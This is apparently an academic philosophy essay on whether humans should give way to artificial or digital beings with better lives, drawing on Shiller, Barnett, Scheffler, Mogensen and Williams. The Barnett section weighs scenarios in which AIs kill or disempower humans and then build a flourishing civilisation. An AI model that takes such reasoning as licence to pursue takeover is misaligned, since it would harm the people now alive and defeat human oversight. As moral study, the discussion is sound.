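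One could reply that polluters make the future worse than it was otherwise going to be, while people who go on having human children do not. Shiller doubts that there is any such default future when so much depends on what we choose. His doubt seems too quick, since people having human children is about as clear a default as there is in history. He also argues that if only harms to the future counted, we could hardly adopt any major policy, because nearly all of them eventually do some harm. This shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms.

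Shiller argues that the human species should end rather than live alongside artificial beings, because land, energy and raw materials are finite, and whatever sustains a human could instead sustain an artificial being with a better life. He draws on Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Shiller sees no reason to exclude artificial children from this principle.

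Shiller proposes a gentle form of extinction. He rules out force and does not ask for suicides. Each human generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He also leaves open whether we are obliged to replace ourselves. People may have a right to have human children, and replacing ourselves may be merely the "good and decent" thing to do.

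One objection to Shiller's argument is that human imperfections give our lives depth. He replies that we could build imperfections into artificial beings, including gambling problems and a tendency to fail at romance, and that humans are unlikely to have the ideal amount by luck. Another objection is that we could perfect human beings instead. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start from scratch, and adds that even perfected humans would need food and space.

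The third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller answers that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that in any case we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. The second answer concedes more than he seems to notice, because if those communities remain, humanity is not extinct, and the disagreement is about how many humans there should be and who gets most of the resources.

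Shiller allows that sceptics could resist the argument in three ways. They can deny that we could create artificial minds, or that we could know we had done so. They can hold that we owe future generations very little. Or they can say that something valuable in us is irreplaceable, though he mentions only our naturalness as a candidate, and he finds it ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue.

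### From "better" to "ought"

Beyond ranking outcomes, Shiller has to show that there is a duty, or at least a strong reason, to create good lives, and that it is strong enough to justify what existing people give up.

Singer supports a reason of this kind with two cases from Parfit. A pregnant woman does not bother to take a harmless pill that would prevent her child from having a serious disability. Another woman does not bother to wait three months before conceiving, although she would then have a different child, without that disability. If the two women have acted equally badly, creating a better-off person can matter as much as benefiting a particular person.

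McMahan points out that the same number of people exist whatever these women do. He suggests comparing saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 with creating a new person who will live to 60. Each option provides sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do each. So the example of the two women supports Shiller's argument only if each artificial child replaces one human child. If ten replace one, Shiller also needs a reason to create additional happy people. McMahan thinks there is such a reason, but that it is weaker than our reasons to benefit those who already exist.

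Even if losses to existing people get a fixed extra weight, enough good artificial lives would outweigh them. Suppose a loss to an existing person counts 100 times as much as the same amount of welfare in a new life. If eight billion people each lose 10 units, the weighted loss is 8 trillion units. A trillion additional artificial lives at 80 units each would contribute 80 trillion.

This makes the phrase "comparatively low cost" important. If it means low compared with the benefit, then almost any loss to eight billion people is low next to a very long utopia, and the principle could require us to make ourselves miserable. Shiller seems to intend something milder, because he says that extinction would have to be possible "in relative comfort". In that case the fourth premise may well be false. Many people want human children and grandchildren very much, and artificial progeny would console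 only some of them. If they would suffer badly from going without, Shiller's principle no longer implies that we should replace ourselves. Even if a strong reason to do so remains, people might be permitted to refuse the sacrifice.

### Barnett on delaying AI

A similar issue arises in the practical dispute over whether to slow AI development. Many who favour slowing it are longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the very distant future. Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces their argument to Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom argues that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because extinction would forfeit an enormous future, while a delay would only postpone it.

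Barnett thinks the longtermist argument for preventing human extinction works much better for asteroids than for AI. An asteroid could leave nobody behind, but AIs that killed or disempowered humans might go on to build a flourishing civilisation, in which case an impartial longtermist would have lost much less. He concludes that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he compares three moral perspectives and finds delay clearly beneficial on only one, which is not total utilitarianism.

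One reply is that AI lives may have no value, because the AIs may not be conscious. Barnett finds that longtermists rarely argue for this, and says that, given the same uncertainty, an AI civilisation might instead be much better than ours. But a totalist doesn't need to be confident that AI lives lack value to favour delay. If civilisation could last a billion years at a constant level of value, a ten-year delay would lose about one part in a hundred million of the total. Delay would be worthwhile if it improved the expected value of the future by one part in a million, perhaps by giving people time to find out which AIs are conscious.

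Another reply is that AIs may have worse values. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* observes that the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they call altruism, and expects this to increase. The commenter adds that humans who keep control could always create AIs later. This is a good but speculative impartial argument for delay, because an AI takeover would be much harder to undo than continued human control. Barnett answers that future AIs will not have arbitrary values, since human data and training methods will shape them. Some of his critics say instead that an AI civilisation would be worse by human standards. That may be true, but it supports Barnett, who asked for a reason that doesn't start from human preferences.

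Finally, a takeover could kill everyone now alive. Barnett agrees that this would be a disaster, but thinks concern for existing people may favour speed. In one of his illustrations, a ten-year pause halves a 2% risk of catastrophe but delays AI-assisted medicine that could have saved 680 million people. On those figures, the pause would save about 80 million existing people in expectation (1% of the world's population), far fewer than would die because of the delay. But the 680 million figure is right only if, without the pause, AI would have prevented every death in the decade, including those in its first year. The comparison also depends on the risk being low, and Barnett accepts that delay makes sense for people who think it is high.

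Barnett is right that, on an impartial view, extinction by AI need not be as bad as extinction by asteroid. But the missing premise could be an impartial claim about which future is likely to contain more welfare, rather than one that favours humans as such. Barnett allows that someone could argue for delay on that basis.

### Extinction, with or without heirs

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, and sorts views on extinction accordingly. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad, because it means losing future happiness, art or unfinished projects. On pro-extinctionist views, Being Extinct would be better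 than continuing to exist.

Shiller's reason for favoring human extinction is unusual among pro-extinctionists. David Benatar, the best-known living pro-extinctionist, wants humans to stop having children because he thinks coming into existence is a harm. Shiller wants humans to stop so that artificial beings with better lives can exist. An equivalence theorist, as Torres is with some qualifications, has no reason to recommend Shiller's plan, but would not object to it if everyone took part freely and nobody suffered.

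The totalist position is less clear. Henry Sidgwick, who held the total view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A totalist should presumably withdraw that charge if happier artificial beings would take humanity's place. Two people can also agree that we must prevent human extinction even though one of them hopes to replace the species, because they may define "humanity" differently. Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Torres notes that a superintelligence could kill every *Homo sapiens* without causing "human extinction" in that sense.

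In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) complains that Torres reviews too little of the literature, uses only two of Bostrom's texts to represent transhumanists and never explains why these three positions are the main ones. The first two complaints are fair, and they weaken Torres's claims about who believes what. The third matters less because the positions cover the obvious possibilities: that Being Extinct makes things worse, better or no different.

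Vilaça also objects to a footnote in which Torres associates him and a co-author with "digital eugenics". In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose artificial successors only as a last resort. They hold that humanity as a whole has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. If runaway climate change or incurable viruses made extinction unavoidable, they would have robots learn the memories, tastes and affections of particular people. A robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* prepares in a similar way to take the place of a dying girl.

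These robots might not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of our value, since they could behave morally and might even restart life from its chemical components. A welfarist would deny that moral behavior alone preserves value. On most accounts, beings who feel nothing have no welfare, so a planet of well-behaved robots would be no better than an empty one unless they succeeded in restarting life. Such robots would not satisfy Shiller, who wants successors whose own lives are good, whether or not they resemble anyone who has lived. Erler worries that the proposal could make people too quick to accept extinction as inevitable when they should be trying to prevent it.

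## The agent-centred prerogative and its limits

Shiller allows that people may have a right to go on having human children, even when artificial ones would live better. He doesn't say how much better the artificial lives could be before people lost that right. Scheffler (1982) offers a rule for setting such limits in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*. His agent-centred prerogative lets people give their own concerns extra weight, but only up to a cap.

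Scheffler starts from Bernard Williams's complaint that consequentialism requires people to spend time on their own projects in strict proportion to the projects' impersonal value. Someone translating Finnish poetry must stop as soon as the same hours would do slightly more good elsewhere. Williams thought that this cuts people off from their own convictions and so attacks their integrity. Scheffler leaves open whether the charge succeeds, since a consequentialist could reply that people will do more good if they rarely think about consequentialism. He relies instead on what he calls the independence of the personal point of view, by which he means that people care about their own projects out of all proportion to the projects' share of overall value, and that this is part of being a person.

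A moral theorist can respond to this fact in two ways. On the maximization strategy, we count the hardship of giving up a project as bad, and require everyone to act so that as many people as possible can carry out their projects. On the liberation strategy, we let people act on their own concerns to some extent, even when that doesn't produce the best outcome. Scheffler claims only that liberation is one reasonable response, not that it is better than maximization.

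In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan argues that people's greater concern for their own projects shows that they would like permission to favour them, but not that they should have it. If wanting permission were enough, egoism would be permissible too. He suggests two possible justifications, though he isn't sure that either works. Perhaps a moral requirement must be able to motivate people, and a general requirement to promote the good cannot. Or perhaps commitments and close relationships are valuable and need some protection from that requirement. The second justification seems more promising for a marriage or a life's work than for the survival of a species, since one has no relationship with most of its members.

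Scheffler leaves the impartial ranking in place, but Cottingham, in *The ethical credentials of partiality*, would not grant the consequentialist that much. He thinks we find value from within our own commitments, and that a detached spectator need not care equally about everybody. Such a spectator might even decide to eliminate people whose lives seem low-grade, as human lives could seem beside those of super-beneficiaries.

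### The multiplier

Scheffler would let each agent give "a certain proportionately greater weight to his own interests" throughout life. An agent may then choose a worse outcome, provided that, for each better outcome open to her, the loss in overall value is not too large in proportion to the sacrifice that outcome would require of her. Scheffler rejects a cruder prerogative that would let people do as they please half the time and make them serve the general good for the other half, because it would split each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and would put no limits on the egoist.

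Kagan calls the exact wording "rather garbled" and tidies it up with a multiplier, M. Let C be the cost that the agent avoids, and S the shortfall, meaning how much worse her chosen outcome is than the better one. She may choose it if

S ≤ M × C

Kagan's own version compares C with L, the total loss to other people, and Scheffler does the same in a later essay, "Prerogatives without Restrictions":

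L ≤ M × C

The shortfall is what others lose minus what the agent saves, so the M needed to permit a refusal is always one higher under the loss formula than under the shortfall formula.

In Hong's example, 100 humans at welfare 1 could make way for 1,000 super-beneficiaries at welfare 100, who could live on the same resources. The humans would lose 100 and the super-beneficiaries would gain 100,000, so the world would be better by 99,900. The humans may refuse only if M is at least 999 on the shortfall formula, or at least 1,000 on the loss formula.

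The choice of formula matters more when the super-beneficiaries don't exist yet. Beings who never exist may not lose anything by not existing. If so, L is zero, and the humans are permitted to refuse however small M is. Anyone who accepts that the digital world is better can't use the shortfall formula to justify refusal in this way, because it compares the values of outcomes rather than what particular beings gain or lose.

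An M of 999 is high but not absurd. Kagan observes that most of us think we need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, and a life is worth far more than that.

The size of the population makes no difference to this result. If one human makes way for ten super-beneficiaries, that human loses 1 and the world has a net gain of 999. If a million humans make way for ten million super-beneficiaries, they lose a million and the world has a net gain of 999 million. The ratio of gain to loss depends only on how much more welfare the newcomers get from the same resources, a thousand times as much in Hong's example. Every human in his sequence may therefore stay if M is 1,000, but none may if M is 500.

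This assumes that humans get the same welfare from every unit of resources, which is unrealistic. Suppose a human town has 100 units of energy. The first 20 keep people fed and warm, and yield 50 units of welfare each. The other 80 heat swimming pools and yield 1 each. Digital minds would get 100 units of welfare from each unit of energy, and M is 10. If the humans had to either keep everything or give everything away, they would be permitted to keep everything. Giving it away would cause them to lose 1,080 units of welfare for a net gain of 8,920, which is only about eight times their loss and so less than M.

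But Scheffler requires a comparison with *each* better outcome. If the humans gave up only the swimming pools, they would lose 80 for a net gain of 7,920, or 99 times as much, so they must give up the pools. They may keep the remaining 20 units, because giving those up too would mean losing another 1,000 for a further net gain of only 1,000. A moderate prerogative could thus protect human lives but not human luxuries.

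### Futures that keep growing

The ratio is no longer constant when humans bear a single loss and the number of beneficiaries is unlimited. Suppose the hundred humans live on the only site from which digital minds could launch ships to other stars. The humans would lose 100 in total by moving away, whatever happened afterwards. If 1,000 digital minds at 100 each would eventually exist as a result, the humans may stay provided that M is at least 999. If a million would exist, M must be at least 999,999. For any finite M, the humans must leave if enough digital minds would exist as a result.

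Mogensen points out in *Moral demands and the far future* that there could be 10^16 future lives if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and always has at least a billion people. On the total view, cutting the risk of extinction by slightly more than one millionth of a percentage point would then be better than saving a hundred million people. You would have to value your own life more than a hundred million times as much as a stranger's to avoid a duty to give it up for such a small reduction.

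Mogensen also cites a less cautious calculation by Bostrom, which gives a 1% chance of being right to estimates that assume our descendants settle other stars and minds run on computer hardware. On that calculation, reducing extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10^20 human lives, and you would need an M of that order to be permitted to refuse.

The average view does little to avoid this problem. In one of Mogensen's examples, a trillion people will live, all at welfare 10 except for 1,000 of the first hundred billion, who have an illness that reduces their welfare to 0. An averagist should leave them uncured if doing so gives roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of making the remaining 900 billion people 1% better off.

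Mogensen argues that an M of 10^20 excuses far too much, even if nothing smaller would let people keep their lives. On plausible assumptions about risk, someone with that M could permissibly refuse to take a one-in-ten-billion risk of death, which is much smaller than the risk of driving to the supermarket, even if taking it were certain to save eight billion people. The same M would allow a human to let billions of existing digital minds die to avoid a slight inconvenience, which nobody who thinks that such minds matter should accept.

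*A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory (1997)* sketches a prerogative on which the weight of a sacrifice is not proportional to its size. The multiplier could then be modest for small sacrifices and enormous for the loss of a life. This would deal with the supermarket case if a tiny risk of death counts as a small sacrifice. But it would give humans little protection when they hand over resources bit by bit. Each transfer would be a small sacrifice with a small multiplier, so humans would have to make it, and they could end up giving away everything they would have been permitted to keep if asked for it all at once. To prevent this, we would have to add up past sacrifices, which is unnecessary with a fixed M.

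Scheffler asks in a footnote whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much others stand to gain. If losing one's life is such a sacrifice, morality could never require a living human to die for digital minds, no matter how many there were. This seems to me the most attractive way to protect people who already exist, but it implies that a single person could rightly let everyone else die to save herself. It also wouldn't protect swimming pools or people who have yet to be born.

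Liam Murphy limits moral demands differently. He holds that each of us owes only what we would owe if everyone did their share, so nobody has to do more because others do less. As Mogensen points out, this doesn't help when full cooperation is itself very demanding. In a simple economic model he describes, capital earns 4% a year, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, and a given percentage rise in consumption is equally valuable to rich and poor. Each generation then ought to save about 97.5% of what it produces, even if every other generation does its part. Shiller's plan is also very demanding under full cooperation, because there would be no humans left if every human did a fair share of making way.

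### Withholding and destroying

Kagan's main objection to the prerogative is that it permits people to do harm as well as to allow it. The formula depends on how much each party loses, and a death is just as great a loss whether I cause it or fail to prevent it. If M is high enough to let me keep $10,000 that could save a stranger's life, it is also high enough to let me kill my rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

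In "Prerogatives without Restrictions", Scheffler replies that the two sums of money are not equally valuable to me. The inheritance comes with horror, shame, the risk of prison and quite possibly a ruined character, so I may well be better off without it. He adds that not killing people usually leaves us free to do almost anything else. I give up very little by not sending poisoned food to famine victims, but I would have to give up a great deal to end the famine.

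Scheffler doubts that killing would really be good even for a contented psychopath, who would feel no horror or shame. He also points out that a general practice of killing for gain would be catastrophic in a way that a general practice of keeping one's money is not. But he concedes that it is unclear how this should count, because the prerogative applies to individual acts rather than general practices.

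Scheffler's last reply is to replace what he calls a pure-cost prerogative, under which only the sizes of the losses matter, with a no-harm prerogative, which lets people favour themselves only if they don't harm others in doing so. He suggests that rules against harming are easier to teach and obey than rules requiring us to prevent harm, and that they fit our ordinary ideas of who is responsible for what. He thinks this argument has considerable force but does not claim to have settled the matter. I find it persuasive as a reason for having such a rule, but less so as an explanation of why killing one's uncle is wrong.

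The two versions differ over what humans may do when they compete with digital minds. Suppose 100 humans with welfare 1 each and 1,000 existing digital minds with welfare 100 each need the same power station, which can support only one group. If the humans already use the station, they can keep it and let the digital minds run down. If the digital minds already use it, the humans can seize it and destroy them. Either way, the humans save 100 units of welfare and the digital minds lose 100,000. On the pure-cost version, the humans may do either if M is high enough, and neither if it isn't. On the no-harm version, they may keep the station but not seize it.

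Scheffler's point about horror and shame does little to protect the digital minds, because many decent people would feel nothing on deleting a program and no court would punish them. His point about general practice is more helpful, since a custom of deleting minds whenever humans could profit would be a disaster for the minds, whose losses count in full. A no-harm rule would protect them better, but it needs a clear line between harming and withholding. Cutting the power to a running mind looks like destroying it if the only copy is lost, but looks more like making it wait if someone has saved the mind and can restart it next year.

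Refusing to create digital minds is easier to defend than either of these, because on most views it harms nobody and so doesn't break a no-harm rule. Mogensen makes a related point in answer to David Sobel, who argues that permissive moral theories are demanding too, because the poor bear the burden of what the rich may keep. When a generation declines to bring about a better future, the people who would have enjoyed it never exist to bear any burden. But the shortfall formula permits a refusal only if it spares the agent some burden. If a laboratory could create a million happy minds without burdening anyone, its staff would have no prerogative to refuse.

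Scheffler also rejects any general restriction on harming people for the sake of the best outcome, so an agent may always bring that outcome about. His theory would permit someone to kill 100 humans to make room for 1,000 super-beneficiaries, since this would be impartially best. On the no-harm version, the victims might not even be allowed to kill their attacker in self-defence, because they would be harming someone to bring about a worse outcome.

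To rule this out, we need a constraint against killing, like the one McMahan recommends. Scheffler agrees that such constraints are intuitively appealing but finds them much harder to explain than a prerogative. They forbid me to kill one person even to stop five others from being killed in the same way. If killing is so bad, it is puzzling that I am forbidden to minimise it.

### Whose cost counts

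So far the hundred humans have acted as one agent with one set of interests. But Scheffler gives the prerogative to individuals, because only individuals have points of view. Suppose M is 1,000 and a single official decides for all hundred humans, herself included. If she refuses only her own replacement, she saves 1 and makes the world worse by 999, which her prerogative allows. If she refuses for everyone, she still saves only 1 for herself but makes the world worse by 99,900, which her prerogative does not allow.

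The problem is easy to fix when the humans are alive and agree with the official. If each of them may refuse, it would be odd if they couldn't appoint someone to refuse for them. The official then acts for a hundred people, so it makes sense to weigh their combined loss against the combined gain.

The fix doesn't work for the committee choosing between 1,000 humans and 10,000 digital minds for an empty moon. The shortfall from choosing humans is 750,000 units of welfare. If the committee could treat the human settlers' 50,000 units as its own, it would need an M of only 15. But the settlers don't exist, so they have appointed nobody and have no projects to protect. If the committee had seven members, and each would lose 1 unit from disappointment at seeing the moon go to digital minds, they would need an M above 107,000 when counting only those losses.

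But living people can have projects that concern the unborn. Many want there to be humans in a thousand years, and Scheffler's prerogative covers projects and commitments as well as comfort. If eight billion people would each lose 10 units of welfare from humanity's end, they could refuse to make way for a trillion digital lives with 80 units each, provided M were at least 999.

The agent-centred prerogative is a real argument for letting people keep their species going, but its strength depends entirely on how much they care about doing so. It would not justify Bramble's last generation, who want no successors, in preferring human children to digital ones. And if digital minds developed projects of their own, they would have prerogatives too.

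### How far kinship reaches

A prerogative for humanity as a whole would depend less on individual attitudes. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, comes close to describing one, though his subject is how economists should weigh future welfare, which many of them discount at a constant yearly rate, δ. Most moral philosophers think this is unfair to people born later. Mogensen replies that partiality need not imply unequal moral status, so perhaps we may care most about our children's generation, somewhat less about our grandchildren's, and so on.

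To show how a group could have such reasons, Mogensen imagines two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, who can rescue people from drowning only by working together. They can save any two of Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger called Zoya. Neither mother has a special reason to prefer the other's child to Zoya, but together they clearly have most reason to save their own two children. In the same way, everyone now alive might together have reason to favour the next generation, who will be *our* children even though most of them will not be mine. The example works just as well if Zoya is a digital mind.

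Mogensen calls this idea global collectivism and admits that much about it is unclear. The relevant group might be all living people or the states that sign treaties. Living people have no shared procedure for making decisions, so they may not be an agent. A parent's reason also cannot simply pass to a group, since humanity is not the mother of Hiroko's son.

The idea is also hard to apply to replacement. Hiroko's reason to save her son depends on there being a son, so it doesn't follow that she had a reason to conceive him rather than help create a digital mind. Kinship therefore seems more useful for deciding how much to leave to human children who will exist anyway than whether there should be any. It may not always favour humans, either. Mogensen uses "kinship" for whatever family relationships give people reasons for partiality, and leaves open how much biology matters. A couple who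 had raised a digital child might have the same reasons as Hiroko.

Partiality to kin also differs from a prerogative because it is not wholly optional. Mogensen thinks people may always put their descendants' welfare before their own, but must favour close family over others to some degree. If he is right, a generation may give up its own comforts for digital minds, but it would need a stronger justification for giving up its children's. Parfit held that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen disagrees, because it seems worse to turn a runaway trolley onto your own child than onto a stranger, even to save five people. However, this reason to spare one's own child does not give one permission to kill other people's children.

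Mogensen thinks common sense lets parents buy luxuries for a child with money that could meet the basic needs of poor children elsewhere, as if their own child's welfare counted hundreds or thousands of times as much. But a distant descendant shouldn't count for less than a living stranger. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, the welfare of someone living 500 years from now has 1/1,710 of the weight of ours. We could justify this discount only if we would also put one of ourselves before 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen finds excessive.

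One might object that humanity as a whole has no living strangers, since every human belongs to it. Mogensen answers that we could have discovered humans on other planets, and it is an accident that we haven't. He says we should give our distant descendants at least as much weight as we would give those humans. He suggests that no future person's welfare should count less than about 1/500 as much as ours.

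If that limit also applied to digital strangers, Hong's humans would have to give way to the 1,000 super-beneficiaries, whose 100,000 units of welfare would count as 200 against the humans' 100. The limit also wouldn't stop far-future lives from outweighing present ones, because 10^16 future lives, each with 1/500 of the weight of ours, would still count for as much as 20 trillion present lives.

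Kinship gives distant future humans little claim on us, because the extra concern we owe to family fades with each generation until only the concern we owe to strangers is left. We may owe that concern to digital minds as well. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the bolder view that nearness in time by itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save. On that view, a digital mind in danger next year could have a stronger claim on us than a human in the year 3000.

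## Partiality toward fellow humans

Kinship weakens over the generations, but a stranger born in the year 3000 will be as human as one's own daughter. Someone looking for a reason to favour distant humans over digital strangers might therefore do better to appeal to shared species membership than to kinship.

In a 2010 essay, Scheffler divided reasons of partiality into those that come from a person's projects, relationships and memberships. A novelist has a special reason to finish her own book, and a man to help his own brother. A member of a large choir has reasons to attend rehearsals and help find new tenors, even if she hardly knows most of the other singers, because she values belonging to the choir. Nobody has a relationship with eight billion people, so if shared humanity gives us reasons of partiality, they are presumably reasons of membership.

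### "It's a human being"

Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of favouring humans as such in his lecture *The Human Prejudice*. He starts by denying that there is any cosmic point of view. Renaissance humanists and Luther disagreed about whether humans were splendid or wretched, but both assumed that the human condition had some definite importance in the scheme of things. Williams rejects that assumption. He also rejects the view, which he suspects Bertrand Russell of holding, that humans have only a tiny amount of cosmic significance, because without a cosmic point of view there is no standard for us to fall short of.

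That leaves our own point of view, from which human beings matter a great deal. Williams says that people who put humans first may only be expressing the fact that humans are more important *to us*, rather than claiming that humans are more important in absolute terms.

A critic will reply that this preference needs a reason. Williams answers that "it's a human being" already works as a reason. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking whether they can reason or plan ahead. He doubts that there is a deeper reason behind this one. We could mention language and culture, but insects do amazing things too. Saying that it is simply better for language and culture to flourish returns us to the cosmic point of view, and saying that we care about them because they are ours only restates the preference. Williams thinks philosophers who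 appeal to rationality and self-awareness, the usual marks of a person, face the same problem.

We can escape this dilemma without appealing to a cosmic point of view. Someone who hates to see her own child in pain may notice that a stranger's pain is no different, and conclude that she should care about that too. Williams agrees that we have reasons to extend our sympathies, even to animals, but he regards this as something humans do from within human life. This is a large concession, because his argument would not show that people were mistaken if they came to care about digital minds as much as they care about each other.

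Utilitarians often explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams says this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu object that an observer who also took on all the happiness would feel no such urge. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, suggests that the happiness might be little consolation. He compares the observer with Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death. Grau also doubts that an observer who could not stay sane should have much authority over how we live. He may be right, but we can calculate the total welfare of many lives without feeling them all, so the observer's breakdown is little evidence about which outcome contains more welfare.

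### The comparison with racism

Singer calls the preference for humans speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. Williams thinks the analogy fails because the attitudes have different structures. Racists have rarely treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason. At first they discriminated without saying why, and when they had to justify themselves, they invented false claims about intelligence or character. People believed these claims because they helped keep the system going. By contrast, people openly support human rights and treat "it's a human being" as a reason without inventing anything to back it up.

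Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident, because a racist could drop the bad science and simply say that white people are his own kind. Grau answers that Williams is describing how prejudices have worked, and never claimed that they had to work that way. Grau is right about Williams, who admits that preferring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. But Savulescu's objection still stands, because a racist who dropped his rationalisations would be just as racist.

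The historical claim is also doubtful. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, observes that people who have to justify treating humans better than animals consistently mention our superior mental abilities. He thinks they make this up after the fact, because they would go on favouring humans who lack those abilities. To test this, he imagines glasses that make rational, self-aware beings glow. If people cared about mental abilities and used species only as a rough guide to them, they would buy the glasses and treat humans who didn't glow as they now treat pigs. Nobody expects them to. If Jaquet is right, people rationalise their preference for humans, just as they rationalise racism.

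Williams mentions another difference. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. Williams says that this is the only question there could be about animals, since they can't ask for or understand justifications. He accepts that this would change if we met creatures who could answer back, and the same would be true if we built them.

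### Which side are you on?

Williams ends by imagining that aliens arrive on Earth. If they wanted to eat us, we would defend ourselves, and it would be crazy to stop and debate their rights. Kind aliens are a harder case. In one version, they are benevolent but unforgettably disgusting, their faces seething with what look like worms, and they want to live with us "rather closely". In another, they are reasonably good-looking and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

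Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". He compares them to Basque separatists, who appeal to loyalty to their own people. Loyalty to one's species is the same sort of ethical idea, and Williams thinks we already rely on it whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We never have to state it, because no other creature we know could appeal to it on behalf of its own species.

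The collaborators need arguments that humans and aliens can share. Williams points out that shared principles might recommend only a non-aggression pact and life at a distance. But if the two species have to live together, the principles may well count against human peculiarities, which the collaborators will then have to give up. Suppose the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. Williams doesn't say that they would be right, or that believers in universal principles would have to agree. But he doesn't see how such believers, if they hesitated, could be sure they weren't giving in to one more self-serving prejudice. The only question left to ask them seems to be "Which side are you on?"

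Singer replies, in a passage Grau quotes, that he is on the side that does what is right. He finds it far-fetched that a fair judge would see no alternative to removing us, but he thinks that if this were true, we should reject our tribal instincts and accept the verdict. Savulescu says people could resist out of self-interest, which can sometimes give them most reason to abandon their moral duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams wanted to know whether a universal moralist could justify resistance on moral grounds. Savulescu also says we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

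Williams's last question about the aliens is hard for people who think we must always bring about the best outcome, but less of a problem for those who believe in moral constraints on doing so. Aliens who kill everyone violate the constraint against killing that McMahan defends, and aliens who alter people's minds without permission violate their autonomy. People could resist the aliens on these grounds without any loyalty to their species, and a fair-minded alien might agree with them.

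Robert Nozick made a similar suggestion about loyalty in his 1983 review of Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights*. He thought that perhaps the members of any species may give their fellows more weight than a neutral view would grant them. If lions were moral agents, we couldn't criticise them for putting other lions first. This principle is agent-relative, so it permits aliens to favour aliens and digital minds to favour digital minds, if they count as a species. It therefore can't settle a dispute between two species, since it may permit each to favour its own side. It also leaves open how much extra weight is allowed, and neither Nozick nor Williams offers anything like Scheffler's multiplier.

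### What makes an attachment worth having

If two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother is drowning on the other, you may save your brother. But if a third stranger were in your brother's place, you could not justify saving him instead of the two on the grounds that he shares your race. Anyone who defends partiality toward humans has to explain why shared humanity is more like a family tie than like shared race.

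A reason of partiality, as Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, define it, has its source in an attachment that someone values for its own sake. To separate families from races, they add that the attachment must really be valuable. (This is the same Savulescu who attacks Williams. He and his colleagues are looking for the best version of an idea that he doubts.)

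Cottingham proposed a test for such attachments. A form of partiality is justified if it would have a place in most plausible blueprints for human flourishing. Loyalty to family passes, but loyalty to race fails because the evidence suggests that people do better in societies that abandon it. Pugh and colleagues think this makes the wrongness of racism depend too much on the evidence, since racial favouritism would pass the test if it turned out to help people flourish. To avoid this, they suggest either showing that racist attitudes are by their nature incompatible with flourishing, or requiring that the relationship have final value, meaning value for its own sake, which need not come from any contribution to welfare.

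On the second repair, we still need to know why brotherhood has final value and whiteness does not. A natural answer is that brothers have usually done things with and for each other, while people can share a skin colour without sharing anything else. Nations are somewhere in between, because most compatriots never meet, but Thomas Hurka has defended national partiality by pointing to the history they share.

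Pugh and colleagues offer a similar account of humanity. Over a long biological and cultural history, humans developed the capacities that distinguish persons from other animals. We share earlier parts of our history with chimpanzees, but we share this part only with other humans. On this account, belonging to the group with that history may have value, but species membership as such does not. The idea is close to G. A. Cohen's remark that one reason to preserve human beings is that "they are us".

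Pugh and colleagues consider how strong such a reason would be by returning to the burning building. One room contains a permanently unconscious human, and another contains a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person. They think you must save the extraterrestrial. If the human is also a person, they find it plausible that you may save the human. They suggest that reasons based on the value of persons may have lexical priority, so that no amount of partiality toward humans could outweigh them. McMahan, whom they cite, doubts that species membership has this kind of value at all. If it did, he thinks it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans than for others.

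If impartial value has lexical priority over partiality, partiality toward humanity is little more than a tie-breaker. It lets you save one human rather than one alien. But if two persons matter more than one, it doesn't let you save one human rather than two aliens, although you may save your brother rather than two strangers. A committee that could evacuate either 1,000 humans or 10,000 digital persons from a dying moon would have to evacuate the digital persons.

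Pugh and colleagues focus mainly on human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other technologies to improve people. Opponents often claim that human nature has intrinsic value, and then struggle to explain why features selected by blind evolution should have it. Opponents who appeal to partiality instead avoid this difficulty. They can accept that a change would be an improvement and still hold that we have some reason to remain as we are, because this nature is ours.

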